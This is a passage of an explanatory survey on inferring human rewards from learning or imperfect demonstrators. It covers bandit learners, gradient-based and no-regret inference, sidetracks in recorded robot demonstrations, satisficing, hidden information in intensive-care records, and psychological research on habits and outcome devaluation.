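An observer that assumed this learner's behaviour had already settled assigned the true reward function a probability of barely more than 4%. An observer that made the opposite mistake, treating a settled demonstrator as a learner, did about as badly. The learner's earliest attempts misled the first observer most, and its error shrank as she approached the behaviour it expected. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before recording starts.

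Discarding a learner's practice attempts, though, loses information that a settled demonstrator doesn't reveal. In small random environments with 16 possible reward functions, a typical attempt by a learner was less informative than one by a settled demonstrator, yet 200 attempts by the learner revealed more in total. The settled demonstrator repeats the same near-best behaviour, while each change in the learner's behaviour reflects how much she liked what had just happened. In the grid, the learner was more informative when β was 2, and the settled demonstrator was more informative when β was 10.

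The observer does not need to know exactly how the demonstrator learns. One family of learners has a parameter λ between 0 and 1. At 0, the learner judges an action by its immediate reward plus her current estimate for the next state, and at 1 she judges it by all the reward that actually followed. When the learner's true λ was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% for every assumed λ from 0 to 0.8. Only the most extreme mismatches were about as harmful as ignoring learning altogether. A probability of 20% is five times the starting probability, but it leaves 80% for wrong answers. The observer also always had the correct β.

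### Helping someone who does not yet know what she likes

Chan and colleagues studied a robot that must both understand and help a person who is still learning. They used the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines, in which someone repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, and receives a reward that depends partly on luck. Their version has four arms and 50 rounds, and each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0 with a fixed, unknown probability. In each round, the person asks for an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and only the person sees the reward.

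One of Chan and colleagues' simulated people follows a rule called win-stay, lose-shift. She repeats an arm after a reward of 1 and switches after a reward of 0. Alone she does poorly, because she never settles on the best arm. But the robot can work out the last reward exactly from each request, so it can learn as if it had seen the rewards itself. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can do as well as the best possible solo learner, so a person who learns badly can be easier to help than one who learns well.

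The next table gives the change in total reward that the robot produced over the 50 rounds.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot has the right model of her | Robot assumes she knows the best arm and sometimes slips |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best average so far | +2.1 | −4.0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.8 | −2.0 |
| Picks each arm as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.6 | −0.2 |
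| Favours arms she is unsure about, with some noise | +2.4 | +1.3 |
| Plans her exploration almost perfectly | −0.7 | −1.5 |

The near-perfect planner had almost nothing to gain, and the robot's training was only approximate. Four of the five learners did worse with a robot that ignored their learning than with no robot. Chan and colleagues explain how this can happen with a robot that always pulls the arm the person has requested most. If early bad luck puts her off the better arm, the robot never pulls it again, and she never gets the reward that would change her mind.

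A roughly correct model was again much better than none. A robot that assumed everyone usually picks the option with the best average so far helped all four of the weaker learners.

### Reading a reward from the direction of improvement

In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) imagine Bob, who speaks no Japanese, watching Alice learn a traditional board game by playing against her grandfather, who is no expert. They ask whether Bob could work out the aim of the game and beat both players. Copying Alice's final strategy would at best make him as good as her. But he has also seen her strategy change, and if each change was an improvement, he can try to work out the aim from those changes.

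Call Alice's policy π₁ before a change and π₂ after it. Jacq and colleagues assume that she works out the Q-value of each action on the supposition that she will go on playing by π₁ afterwards. She then adopts the policy

π₂(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α), where α sets how varied her choices remain.

An observer that knows both policies, α, the discount factor and the effects of each action can reverse this step. One reward function that explains the change is

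r(s, a) = α log π₂(a | s) + αγ × (the expected KL divergence of π₂ from π₁ in the next state).

The first term, apart from the factor α, is the trivial reward that fits any behaviour. If Alice had stopped learning, the two policies would be equal, the KL divergence would be 0, and only the trivial reward would remain. Her learning adds the second term. Alice judged each move as if she would keep playing the old way, so she undervalued moves that led to positions where her play was about to improve. The divergence is largest in those positions and corrects for the undervaluing.

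The recovered reward is correct up to adjustments like the 90 and 100 in the phone example. Giles and Chan's learner could reveal such adjustments because she learned by trial and error. Alice calculates her Q-values exactly, so the adjustments cancel and don't affect her play.

In a small grid, Jacq and colleagues gave the observer two exact policies, which scored −19.7 and 0.7. An agent trained on the reward the observer inferred scored 5.68, the maximum. They then tested the method on simulated robots, where the observer saw only samples of behaviour and the learner followed a different learning rule. On a scale where 0 is the score of the first policy observed and 1 is the score of the last, the observer reached 1.54 with a reaching arm, 1.40 with a two-legged runner and 1.53 with a four-legged walker. The learners had stopped training early, so they were easier to beat than an expert.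 The observer scored −0.99 with the one-legged robot, Hopper. Jacq and colleagues suspect that Hopper fell so often early in training that the method treated falling as rewarding.

Real learners also sometimes get worse. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, therefore assume only that the learner adjusts her behaviour in the direction that would raise her reward fastest, called the gradient. A step in that direction can overshoot and leave her worse off, but the direction is still informative about her reward.

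A driver learning a new circuit might have a reward that is a weighted sum of speed and safety. Suppose braking one unit earlier lowers speed by 1 and raises safety by 2, while taking a bend one unit wider raises both by 1. If speed has a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 3, the gradient is −1 + 2 × 3 = 5 for braking and 1 + 3 = 4 for the bend. An observer that sees these two habits change in the ratio 5 to 4 can work out that safety has three times the weight of speed, without knowing how large the driver's steps are.

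Ramponi and colleagues report that their method recovered the right reward weights in a grid even from learners that did not follow the gradient. It also found a good reward for Hopper. However, the comparison with the earlier method favours theirs, because they supplied a short list of relevant features, such as how far the robot had moved, while the earlier method had to learn a reward with a neural network.

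### What a no-regret learner reveals

Both of these methods assume a particular way of learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Gould and Russell asked in May 2026 what an observer can infer while assuming much less. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the first kind of demonstrator is a no-regret learner. Regret is the reward she has lost by not always taking the best action. After T steps it is

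regret = Σ (R(best action) − R(action taken)), summed over the T steps.

She is a no-regret learner if this total grows more slowly than T, so that her average loss per step shrinks towards zero. For example, if her regret is at most the square root of T, she has lost at most 10 after 100 mornings and at most 100 after 10,000, so the limit on her average loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01. She can keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become rare or small enough.

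An observer can easily infer the best action from such a learner. It predicts a reward of 1 for her last action and 0 for every other action. A robot that acts on these predictions copies her one step late, which is closer to imitation than to working out what she wants. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the robot's total loss is at most 1 more than hers. When there are many states, it copies her last action in the same state and loses at most 1 more than she does for each state.

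Her behaviour may not show how strongly she prefers mugs to plates. Suppose she opens the mug cupboard every morning from the first. She has no regret if mugs are worth 1 and plates 0, or if both are worth the same. Because she behaves identically in both cases, any prediction of the size of her preference must be wrong by a fixed amount per morning in at least one of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that no method can recover reward sizes from every no-regret learner, however long the learner is observed.

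Some no-regret learners do reveal how much better one arm is than another, provided the observer knows their rule. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that tries all the arms in turn and drops an arm once the evidence against it is strong enough, so arms close to the best stay in longer. Over 10,000 rounds with rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's formula implies a gap of about 0.5 from the best arm for an arm dropped after 295 tries, and about 0.25 for one dropped after 1,179. Another no-regret learner tries arms at random for a fixed period and then commits to the best. Because the length of that period doesn't depend on the rewards, the observer learns which arm won but not by how much. Guo and colleagues also prove that, in general, the error in an arm's estimated reward cannot shrink faster than one over the square root of the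 number of times the learner tried it, so the observer can estimate a poor arm accurately only if the learner gives up reward by trying it often.

### What a Boltzmann learner reveals

The second kind of demonstrator in the 2026 paper chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates that approach the true rewards. With a fixed β, she continues to take worse actions some of the time, so the observer can keep learning from how often she does so how much worse they are. With β = 1 and the assumption that rewards add up to 0, the observer can convert the earlier counts of 73 and 27 mornings into rewards of 0.5 for the mug cupboard and −0.5 for the plate cupboard. Her early mornings distort these counts, but they make up a shrinking share of the record. If the total error in her own estimates grows like the square root of T, the observer's total error does too, apart from a logarithmic factor,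 so its average error shrinks towards zero.

The guarantee holds only if the observer knows β, and only once the demonstrator has tried every action. The error bound is also inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action, so an action the demonstrator takes 1% of the time multiplies the bound by 100.

| What the observer has to find | No-regret learner | Learner approaching a Boltzmann policy |
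|---|---|---|
| The best action | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| The probabilities with which a Boltzmann-rational person would choose | Proved impossible in general | Conjectured |
| How much better each action is | Proved impossible in general | Proved possible, under the conditions above |

The two open conjectures, one for a single state and one for many, concern the middle row. Under each conjecture, the total error in the predicted probabilities, measured by KL divergence, grows no faster than the square root of T, and this limit does not get worse when one action is rare. The conjectures, if correct, would imply matching limits for the best action.

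An observer that sees no rewards can also infer only what the learner believes about the options. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) aim to infer those beliefs in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*. If the woman tried the new tea on a day when the milk was off, her behaviour reflects her low opinion of the tea, which may be wrong. For a broad family of learners that choose at random in a structured way, they show how to recover the differences in value a learner perceives between options from the probability that she picks each one.

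The observer can infer the learner's preferences from her choice probabilities only while she is still exploring. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, if the observed frequency of her favourite option rises from 60% to 61%, the inferred gap in value between the two options grows by 0.04. If it rises from 99% to 99.9%, the gap grows by 2.3, so a tiny error in counting becomes a large error about her preferences. Measuring the probabilities also takes many observations. In one simulation, the learner made at least 500 choices before each update of her beliefs so that the observer could count them.

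### Trade-offs in a new situation

Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that knowing only the best action may be of little use when the inferred reward has to guide behaviour in a different environment. Suppose a robot has watched the woman choose tea over coffee every morning. While there is tea in the kitchen, the robot can repeat her routine without knowing how much she prefers it. If the tea runs out, the robot can make coffee at once or go to the shop for tea, but the delay would lower her reward by 1. The robot should make coffee if tea gives her 0.1 more reward than coffee, and go to the shop if tea gives her 3 more. She would have chosen tea every morning in either case, so the robot can't tell from her choices which to do.

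Even the positive result for Boltzmann learners covers only part of this problem. When there are many states, it recovers Q-values whose total in each state is set by convention. A proof by Jacq and colleagues implies that this leaves room for adjustments like the 90 and 100. The inferred reward may therefore fail in a kitchen where the same actions have different results, as it may with the standard models of settled demonstrators.

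### When change is not improvement

All these results assume that the learner improves, or at least that experience pushes her towards what she wants. A no-regret learner's average loss must vanish, and a Boltzmann learner's estimates must approach the truth. Jacq and colleagues require each policy to be better than the last. Ramponi and colleagues allow setbacks but still assume that she is trying to improve. Even someone who follows win-stay, lose-shift and never settles on one option moves away from whatever has just disappointed her.

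The experiments could not test whether people satisfy this assumption, because every learner was a program written to satisfy it or something close to it. Giles and Chan leave open whether their model suits human learning. Suppose the woman goes, over a year, from checking her phone once while the kettle heats to checking it five times. An observer that assumes improvement will infer that she has been discovering how much she enjoys her messages. If the habit has been growing against her wishes, that inference is backwards, and a steadier increase would make the observer more confident in it.

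## What recorded human demonstrations contain

A simulated demonstrator makes only the mistakes that a researcher programmed. Finding out which mistakes real people make requires recording them and going through the recordings second by second, which few robot learning researchers have done.

### Forty passers-by and a jar of toppings

Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration Sidetracks*, analysed recordings of 40 passers-by from a university atrium, who each used a game controller to steer a robot arm. The task was to take one of four jars of toppings from a shelf, carry it to a cup of ice cream and pour. Each person had up to three minutes to practise and then one attempt, and 33 of the 40 succeeded.

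The researchers replayed the recordings in a simulator. Two robotics experts labelled the stretches that did not advance the task efficiently, and a third checked their labels. A script found the pauses. Fang and colleagues call these stretches sidetracks and describe four kinds:

| Sidetrack | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Exploration | Tries out several controls, often near the start, with no bearing on the task |
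| Mistake | Repeats one kind of movement that does not help or does harm |
| Pause | Touches no control for at least a second |
| Alignment | Moves the arm back and forth and ends up closer to the target |

Sidetracks took up about 48% of the recorded time. People averaged 14.5 of them in a recording of about 84 seconds, although the number varied widely. At least three of the four kinds appeared in 62.5% of the recordings. Most of these people completed the task, so labelling each recording as a success or failure would not reveal the sidetracks.

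The sidetracks also seemed to cluster at transitions between parts of the task, such as when the arm had reached the jar and the person had to start gripping it. Fang and colleagues marked a window around each transition and found that 54.7% of the sidetracks fell inside these windows. If the windows covered 40% of the recording, as their description suggests, only 40% of the sidetracks would have fallen inside under an even spread.

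Fang and colleagues also found that 59% of the mistakes, 52% of the exploration and 38% of the pauses fell within four seconds of a change of phase. These figures are harder to interpret because they do not report what an even spread would produce. The task has seven phases and therefore six changes. If the window was four seconds on each side of a change, it could cover 48 of the 84 seconds, or 57%, so an even spread could produce similar figures. If the window was four seconds in total, it covered at most 29%, and the clustering is clear.

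Alignment had a clearer pattern, starting and ending within 10 centimetres of a jar or the cup in 73% of cases. This is partly true by definition, because the experts looked for movements that brought the arm closer to its target. The pattern also fits Fang and colleagues' explanation that people make more corrections where the task demands precision.

### Why random noise is a poor substitute

Researchers often test methods for learning from imperfect demonstrations by replacing some of an expert program's actions with random ones. If they replaced 48% of the actions in a program that took five actions per second, the rate in the ice-cream recordings, a run of bad actions would last 0.4 seconds on average. The sidetracks in the recordings averaged about 2.8 seconds.

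Random errors tend to cancel out over many recordings because they point in different directions. But if most people fumble in front of the jar, more recordings will only make the fumbling look more typical. The Boltzmann formula doesn't account for this shared fumbling either, because it models each action as a separate random draw. An observer using it could conclude from the back-and-forth that people like having the arm near the jar.

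One remedy is to copy the most common action in each state, which works if errors are random and the right action remains the most frequent. Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, point out that this can fail when a struggling user repeatedly returns to the same state, because the wrong actions there may outnumber the right ones. They collected 1,200 demonstrations of five tasks, mostly from 15 people with no robotics experience, who steered the robots by tilting a phone. Some of these people completed the task despite wandering into states unrelated to it, while others followed an expert's route most of the way and failed at the end.

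An earlier collection from 2021, robomimic, compared operators of different skill. For the task of moving a can to a bin, it has 300 demonstrations from six people, two of them better operators, two adequate and two worse. According to Sojib and Begum, ordinary cloning became less accurate with such mixed data, even though every recording ended in success. But a version of cloning with memory became more robust, because the inefficient routes passed through more states. Detours can therefore help a robot that only has to copy, since it is less likely to reach a state that no demonstration covers.

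The ice-cream study covers only one task and one controller, with people who were new to the robot. Labels such as "exploration" require an expert to judge what someone was trying to do. Fang and colleagues did not train a robot on the recordings, so they did not measure how much harm the sidetracks cause. Still, their results are a good reason to doubt that a method that handles random noise will also handle human demonstrations.

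### A controller that moves one axis at a time

The arm in the ice-cream study could move in several directions at once, but people used only one control 75% of the time it was moving, probably because combining controls takes more mental effort. The arm's path then consists of straight segments joined by corners. An observer that assumes efficiency would have to explain the corners as a preference.

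*When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, by Li, Jain and colleagues, treats such people as competent but constrained. The demonstrator reaches the right goal by the best route the controls allow, and the robot should find a better one. Li and colleagues start from a reward much like Edwards and Isbell's, in which a state's value is lower the more frames remain after it in the recording, and add a way to value states that no demonstrator visited.

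An earlier version of this reward pushed the value of unfamiliar states towards zero, which discouraged shortcuts. The new method looks for two states on the robot's own path whose values the network predicts with confidence. It then fills in the states between them:

estimated distance = d₁ + (t/n)(d₂ − d₁), and value = δ^(estimated distance).

d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the goal where the robot leaves and rejoins the demonstrated route, t counts the robot's steps since leaving, n is the number of steps it takes to rejoin, and δ is a discount factor. Suppose δ is 0.95, and the robot leaves the route 40 steps from the goal and rejoins it five steps later, 10 steps from the goal. The four states in between get distances of 34, 28, 22 and 16. Their values rise from 0.17 to 0.44, so every step of the shortcut earns a reward.

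In a simulated maze where the demonstrator could accelerate only a tenth as hard as the robot, the robot using the new method reached the goal every time, in an average of 100 steps. It took 113 steps with the earlier reward, and cloning succeeded in only 12% of attempts. In the most realistic test, people demonstrated lifting a cube using a controller that moved one axis at a time. On a real arm, a policy cloned from these demonstrations took 100 seconds per trial, compared with 12 for the new method. Only this task had human demonstrators. In the other four, Li and colleagues used a program as the demonstrator and restricted what it could do.

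The method drops the assumption that people move efficiently, but it still assumes that the last state is the goal and that earlier states are further from it. It also treats all slowness as a limitation. Someone who puts a cup down slowly because a child is asleep next door produces the same recording as someone with a slow controller, and the robot learns to move faster in both cases.

### Stopping at good enough

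People also perform tasks imperfectly because they see no reason to do better. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people who face difficult decisions look for an acceptable option rather than the best one, which he called satisficing. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos et al., 2025) applies this idea to demonstrations. A novice who lands a simulated spacecraft without crashing may be content with a slow, jerky landing. Standard IRL would search for a reward function that makes the jerkiness nearly optimal.

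Their method does not try to find out what the person would accept. It trains a robot to do better than the demonstration on every cost at once, such as the distance from the landing pad and the speed of rotation. A robot that achieves this must be acceptable to the person, whatever weight she gives to each cost. For each cost, the training penalty is

max(0, α × (robot's cost − demonstrator's cost) + 1), where α sets how large a margin the robot needs.

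Suppose α is 1 and a player lands 3 units from the pad with a rotation of 2. If the robot lands 1 unit away with a rotation of 2.5, its penalties are 0 for distance and 1.5 for rotation, so training tries to reduce the rotation. A demonstration that the robot already beats comfortably on every measure adds no penalty, so poor demonstrations don't affect training and nobody needs to label them.

The experiments included Lunar Lander, which Hong and colleagues also used. The demonstrations for this game came from a partly trained program and from non-expert human players. The table gives average scores in the game.

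| | Simulated demonstrators | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations themselves | 113 | 173 |
| Behavioural cloning | 164 | −75 |
| Adversarial imitation (GAIL) | 256 | −254 |
| Reward inferred from ranked demonstrations (T-REX, using the same costs) | 195 | −310 |
| Satisficing method | 268 | 193 |

The human players scored higher than the program, yet the three rival methods learned far less from the humans. This fits the view that human errors are harder to learn from than a program's. The comparison isn't exact, because the human version of the game had different controls. The satisficing result is also fragile, since four other variants of the method scored between −487 and 6 on the human data.

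*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* also reports how often a robot beat a demonstration on every cost, divided by how often one demonstration beat another. On Lunar Lander with simulated demonstrators, this ratio was 1.03 for the satisficing method and at most 0.02 for the rivals. On Hopper, it was 6.40 for adversarial imitation and 1.63 for the satisficing method. These figures come from the list of costs, and nobody asked the players what they would have accepted. The guarantee also requires that the list be complete and contain only things the person would rather have less of.

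### What the record leaves out

A decision can also look wrong because the person knew something that the record omits. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. If a quarter of the patients have low blood pressure but the record omits blood pressure, standard IRL infers that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

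Economists already read the Boltzmann formula as describing someone who acts on considerations the observer cannot see. Benac and colleagues try to measure how much the observer would have to be missing. They first fit one reward function to all the recordings and freeze it. They then look for the smallest adjustments to the reward in each recording that would make the person's actions look nearly optimal:

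reward in recording n = shared reward + adjustments for recording n.

The test used simulated travellers who followed hidden instructions to turn left or right. The average size of the adjustments was 1.2 when there was one hidden choice, 1.1 when a single hidden instruction governed two turns, and 2.7 when each turn had its own instruction. The measure therefore depended on how much information was missing, not on how many turns that information affected.

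One study used records of 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, doctors gave fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither.

| What the observer sees | Treatments matched by the shared reward | Matched after adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and weakly informative measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
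| Time and all 14 measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

The rise from 63.2% to 89.4% is weak evidence that the doctors were right. The method fits up to 120 adjustable numbers per stay to the same treatments it then explains, and an average stay contains only about 59 recorded steps. A penalty keeps most of the numbers near zero, but we should still expect a good match. The sizes of the numbers are more informative, because they fell by more than half when the observer could see measurements that matter to doctors and hardly changed when it saw measurements that don't.

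Benac and colleagues explicitly assume that the doctors are near-optimal experts. Their method would also attribute a doctor's habit of giving fluids too early to missing information. In the kitchen example, the video would not show a phone buzzing in the woman's pocket, and the method could attribute her glance at the phone to that buzz rather than to a wandering mind, but it would explain a compulsive glance the same way.

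### Estimating how skilled each person is

When several people demonstrate a task, an observer can compare them. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each person two parameters. One is the familiar β, for how reliably she picks the action she thinks best. The other, ε, is the difference between the reward she acts on and the true one:

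P_i(a | s) ∝ exp(β_i Q_i(s, a)), where Q_i is calculated from the reward r + ε_i.

The program estimates the reward r, which everyone shares, together with two values for each person: β, how reliably they choose actions, and ε, the error in their idea of the reward. People with a higher β have more influence on the estimate of r. An earlier version, ILEED, was based on behavioral cloning and allowed for unreliable choices but not for a mistaken idea of the reward.

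The formula contains only the sum of the true reward r and each person's error ε, so the data alone cannot separate the two. Suppose three people behave as if checking a phone were worth 1, 2 and 6. The true value could be 3, with errors of −2, −1 and 3, or it could be 0, with errors of 1, 2 and 6. Beliaev and Pedarsani add a penalty on large errors, which favours the first answer because its squared errors add up to 14 instead of 41. This is reasonable if people's errors roughly cancel out. If all three people have the same bad habit, the program treats part of the habit as the true reward.

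In a grid with simulated demonstrators, the method performed 30.3% better than maximum-entropy IRL on average. Another test combined simulated experts with recordings of skilled people playing two Atari games. Adding the human recordings raised the score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Qbert. Without the estimates of skill, the underlying method gained almost nothing from them (754 to 755, and 8,092 to 8,182). The human recordings also differed from the simulated ones in colour and frame rate, so the program may have been correcting for the source of the video as much as for skill.

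The method requires knowing which recordings came from the same person. Large collections do not always include this information, and a person's skill can change during a session.

### Copying what the person meant to do

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, do without these labels. They assume that every demonstration is an attempt to show the same consistent policy, and that each recorded action lies within a distance Δ of the one the person intended. Their program may replace a recorded action with any other inside that radius. It looks for a policy that is as certain as possible about what to do in each state while staying within the radius of the recorded actions. Its training loss is

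−Σ Σ p(a′ | s) log π(a′ | s).

The first sum runs over the recorded actions and the second over every action a′ within Δ of each one. π is the policy being trained, and p is the same policy with its probabilities rescaled to add up to 1 over the actions within Δ.

Suppose three people are teaching a robot to play air hockey and move the paddle at speeds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 towards a puck in the same position. If Δ is 0.2, any speed from 0.6 to 0.7 is close enough to all three, and the robot can settle on one speed in that range. Ordinary cloning would learn a spread of speeds around 0.63. A pause is harder to correct because it is recorded as a speed of 0, and a Δ large enough to reach 0.6 would also allow the program to ignore real differences between situations. If Δ is 0, the method is the same as cloning, and if Δ is too large, it can do worse.

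Sagheb and Losey tested the method on a real robot arm, using two minutes of air hockey from each of 20 people. Over 50 trials per method, their robot hit the puck more often than robots trained by cloning, by a version of ILEED that was not given the demonstrators' names, or by a method that favours the most common action. The last method had sometimes performed best when a simulated demonstrator made random errors, because the most common action was then the correct one. It lost this advantage with the human players, which supports the case against testing only with random noise.

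The assumption of a single intended policy suits air hockey, where everyone wants to hit the puck, but it suits kitchen tasks less well. If one person warms the cup before making tea and another doesn't, both may be doing exactly what they intended.

### Recognising a goal from habitual detours

An observer can learn which detours a person takes toward each goal instead of correcting for them. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) describe in *GRAIL* someone who can walk to the shops by two equally short routes but always takes the one through a park to the north. One morning she leaves home heading east. An observer that assumes only efficiency considers the shops and her workplace equally likely, while one that knows her habit concludes that she is going to work.

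GRAIL trains a separate policy for each possible goal by imitating recordings of people or programs pursuing it. Given the beginning of a new recording, it compares each action with the action each policy would have taken. It picks the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared difference.

One test of GRAIL used a small grid in which every route included pointless turns. The score reflects both missed goals and false identifications, and 1 is perfect. With six possible goals and 30% of the route visible, the cloning version of GRAIL scored 0.84, while a method that had learned efficient behaviour for each goal scored 0.57. With two goals and 10% of the route visible, GRAIL scored slightly lower than that method (0.80 against 0.83). When the demonstrator consistently favoured one of several equally short routes, every version of GRAIL was nearly perfect and the other method was close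 to chance.

GRAIL needs recordings already sorted by goal, and it can only choose from the goals on its list. The demonstrators were all programs, and they had the same quirks in training and testing. If these conditions held for a woman making tea in a kitchen, her habit of going to the wrong cupboard would help an observer recognise the task. The observer would still not know whether she liked going there, and might no longer recognise the task if she stopped.

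### Task success and correct rewards

Most of these studies measure how well a robot performs. None compares an inferred reward with what a recorded person wanted.

| Study | Who demonstrated | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | People in one task, programs in four | Success and length of the route |
| Shah, Agadakos and colleagues | Lunar Lander players, and programs | Scores, and costs compared with the demonstrations |
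| Benac and colleagues | Intensive-care doctors, and programs | Match with recorded actions, and size of the adjustments |
| Beliaev and Pedarsani | Atari players, and programs | Scores, and the inferred reward compared with the true one in one simulated grid |
| Sagheb and Losey | 20 people, robomimic's six operators, and programs | Task performance, including hits in air hockey |
| Elhadad and colleagues | Programs | Goals correctly recognised |

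Only Beliaev and Pedarsani compare an inferred reward with the true one. They used a grid where simulated demonstrators visited one corner too often. Maximum-entropy IRL overvalued that corner, and Beliaev and Pedarsani's method largely corrected the error. But the demonstrators followed the formula that the method assumes, and the comparison is a figure showing one case. Beliaev and Pedarsani say they cannot guarantee a better reward estimate in general.

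## Habits, play and changing goals in people and animals

Psychologists who study habits change how much a task's result is worth to a person, because this shows whether the person is acting for the result or only repeating what they usually do. None of the researchers who recorded people went on to do this.

### Actions that outlast their purpose

Psychologists use a procedure called outcome devaluation to test whether an action is goal-directed or a habit. An animal learns to do something for a reward, the experimenter makes the reward worthless, and the animal gets another chance to act. The action was goal-directed if the animal now does it less, and a habit if the animal carries on as before.

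In the classic experiment, reported in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, giving some of them 100 rewarded presses and others 500. Some rats from each group then received pellets followed by an injection that made them ill, which made them averse to the pellets. Adams then gave the rats the lever again, but without pellets, so they couldn't learn during the test that pressing now produced something they disliked. Among the rats trained with 100 presses, those that had been made ill pressed less than those that hadn't. Among the rats trained with 500, both pressed about as much.

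An observer applying standard IRL to the final test would conclude that the heavily trained rats still wanted sugar. Adams knew they didn't, but only from what had happened away from the lever.

The evidence in people is disputed. In *A Specific Role for Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum in Human Habit Learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009), people pressed buttons for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with three days of practice kept pressing for it, while those with one day cut back. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people experimentally. According to *Impulsivity and compulsivity are differentially associated with automaticity and routine*, more training seems to strengthen habits in animals, but experiments don't seem to show this in humans.

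Habits people already have are easier to detect than habits trained in a laboratory. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), Neal and colleagues gave cinema-goers fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale kind, although they disliked it. In a meeting room, people with the same habit ate less of the stale popcorn. A few days of laboratory training may be too short to form a habit as strong as one built over years of film-going.

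Even clinicians who can question a person disagree about which actions are habits. *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity* describes a debate over compulsions such as repeated checking. One account holds that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder check in order to reduce distress, so the checking has a goal. The other holds that a cue sets off an urge unrelated to what the person currently wants. A video of a man checking his front door four times fits both accounts. In the study's phone reports, compulsivity was much more closely related to urges than to obsessions or anxiety, which favours the habit account, though someone can also feel an urge for relief that they do want.

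### How much of daily life is habitual

Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, ran two diary studies in which people reported every hour on what they were doing, thinking and feeling. They counted behaviour as habitual if the person did it almost daily in a stable context. While doing it, people were likely to be thinking about something else. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits a repeat performance*, estimated from diary studies of students and people in the wider community that about 45% of everyday behaviours are habitual.

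A more recent study, *How habitual is everyday life?* (Rebar, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes between starting an action out of habit, such as going to the kettle, and carrying it out by habit, such as making the tea without thinking about the steps. The researchers prompted 105 people by phone six times a day for a week and asked about both.

| Source | People | What counts as habitual | Share of behaviour |
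|---|---|---|---|
| Neal and colleagues, on diary studies | Students and community members | Repeated in the same place almost every day | About 45% |
| Rebar and colleagues | 105 people | Begun out of habit | 65% |
| Rebar and colleagues | The same 105 people | Carried out by habit | 88% |

Whether a behavior counts as a habit depends on the definition. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* defines a habit by how regularly someone does something when the situation allows it. Going to mass every Christmas Eve is then as habitual as switching off the lights on leaving a room, though it could never be a habit by the diary standard.

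None of these definitions depends on whether the person would stop if the result lost its value. A woman who makes tea at the same counter every morning has a habit by the diary standard, even if she would stop once she no longer liked tea. An IRL observer would be right to infer that she wants the tea. The 45% and 65% figures are therefore poor estimates of how often habit would mislead such an observer.

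Rebar and colleagues also found that 76% of behaviours agreed with what the person intended. If 65% began out of habit and only 24% went against or without an intention, then at least 41% were both habitual and intended. So by these reports, most habitual behaviour was also intended. The 76% figure relies on people knowing their own intentions, and someone who notices that she is holding her phone may decide that she meant to pick it up.

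### The drive to a former workplace

A man who has changed jobs sets out for the swimming pool on a day off, but turns towards his old office at the junction where the two routes split.

An observer that assumes he chose the drive deliberately has to infer that he values something along that road. If the recording stops in the office car park, a method that infers goals from the last frame will identify the car park as his goal. If he notices his mistake and drives back to the pool, IRL can treat a single detour as noise. But if he makes the same mistake on most of his days off, IRL will infer that he prefers the detour.

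His habit may still carry information about what he once wanted. Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, describe habitual behaviour as typically model-free, which means that he doesn't work out the consequences of an action before taking it. He relies on a value stored from earlier experience. Suppose that each trip moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards what the trip turned out to be worth:

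new stored value = old stored value + 0.1 × (worth of this trip − old stored value).

After hundreds of commutes worth 5 each, the stored value of the turn towards the office is close to 5. The stored value of the turn towards the pool started at 0 and has reached 2.6 after ten trips worth 4 each.

| Turn | Stored value | What it is worth to him today |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the old office | 5 | 0 |
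| Towards the pool | 2.6 | 4 |

If he chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 but uses the stored values, he has a 92% chance of turning towards the office. An observer that watched many people in his position and applied the same formula would infer that the office is worth 2.4 more than the pool, when it is worth 4 less. The inference would have been roughly right a year earlier, when he still worked there.

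The stored value falls only when he makes the drive and finds nothing there. It would take seven wasted trips to bring it below the value of the pool. A planner would correct the mistake at once, because he knows he no longer works there.

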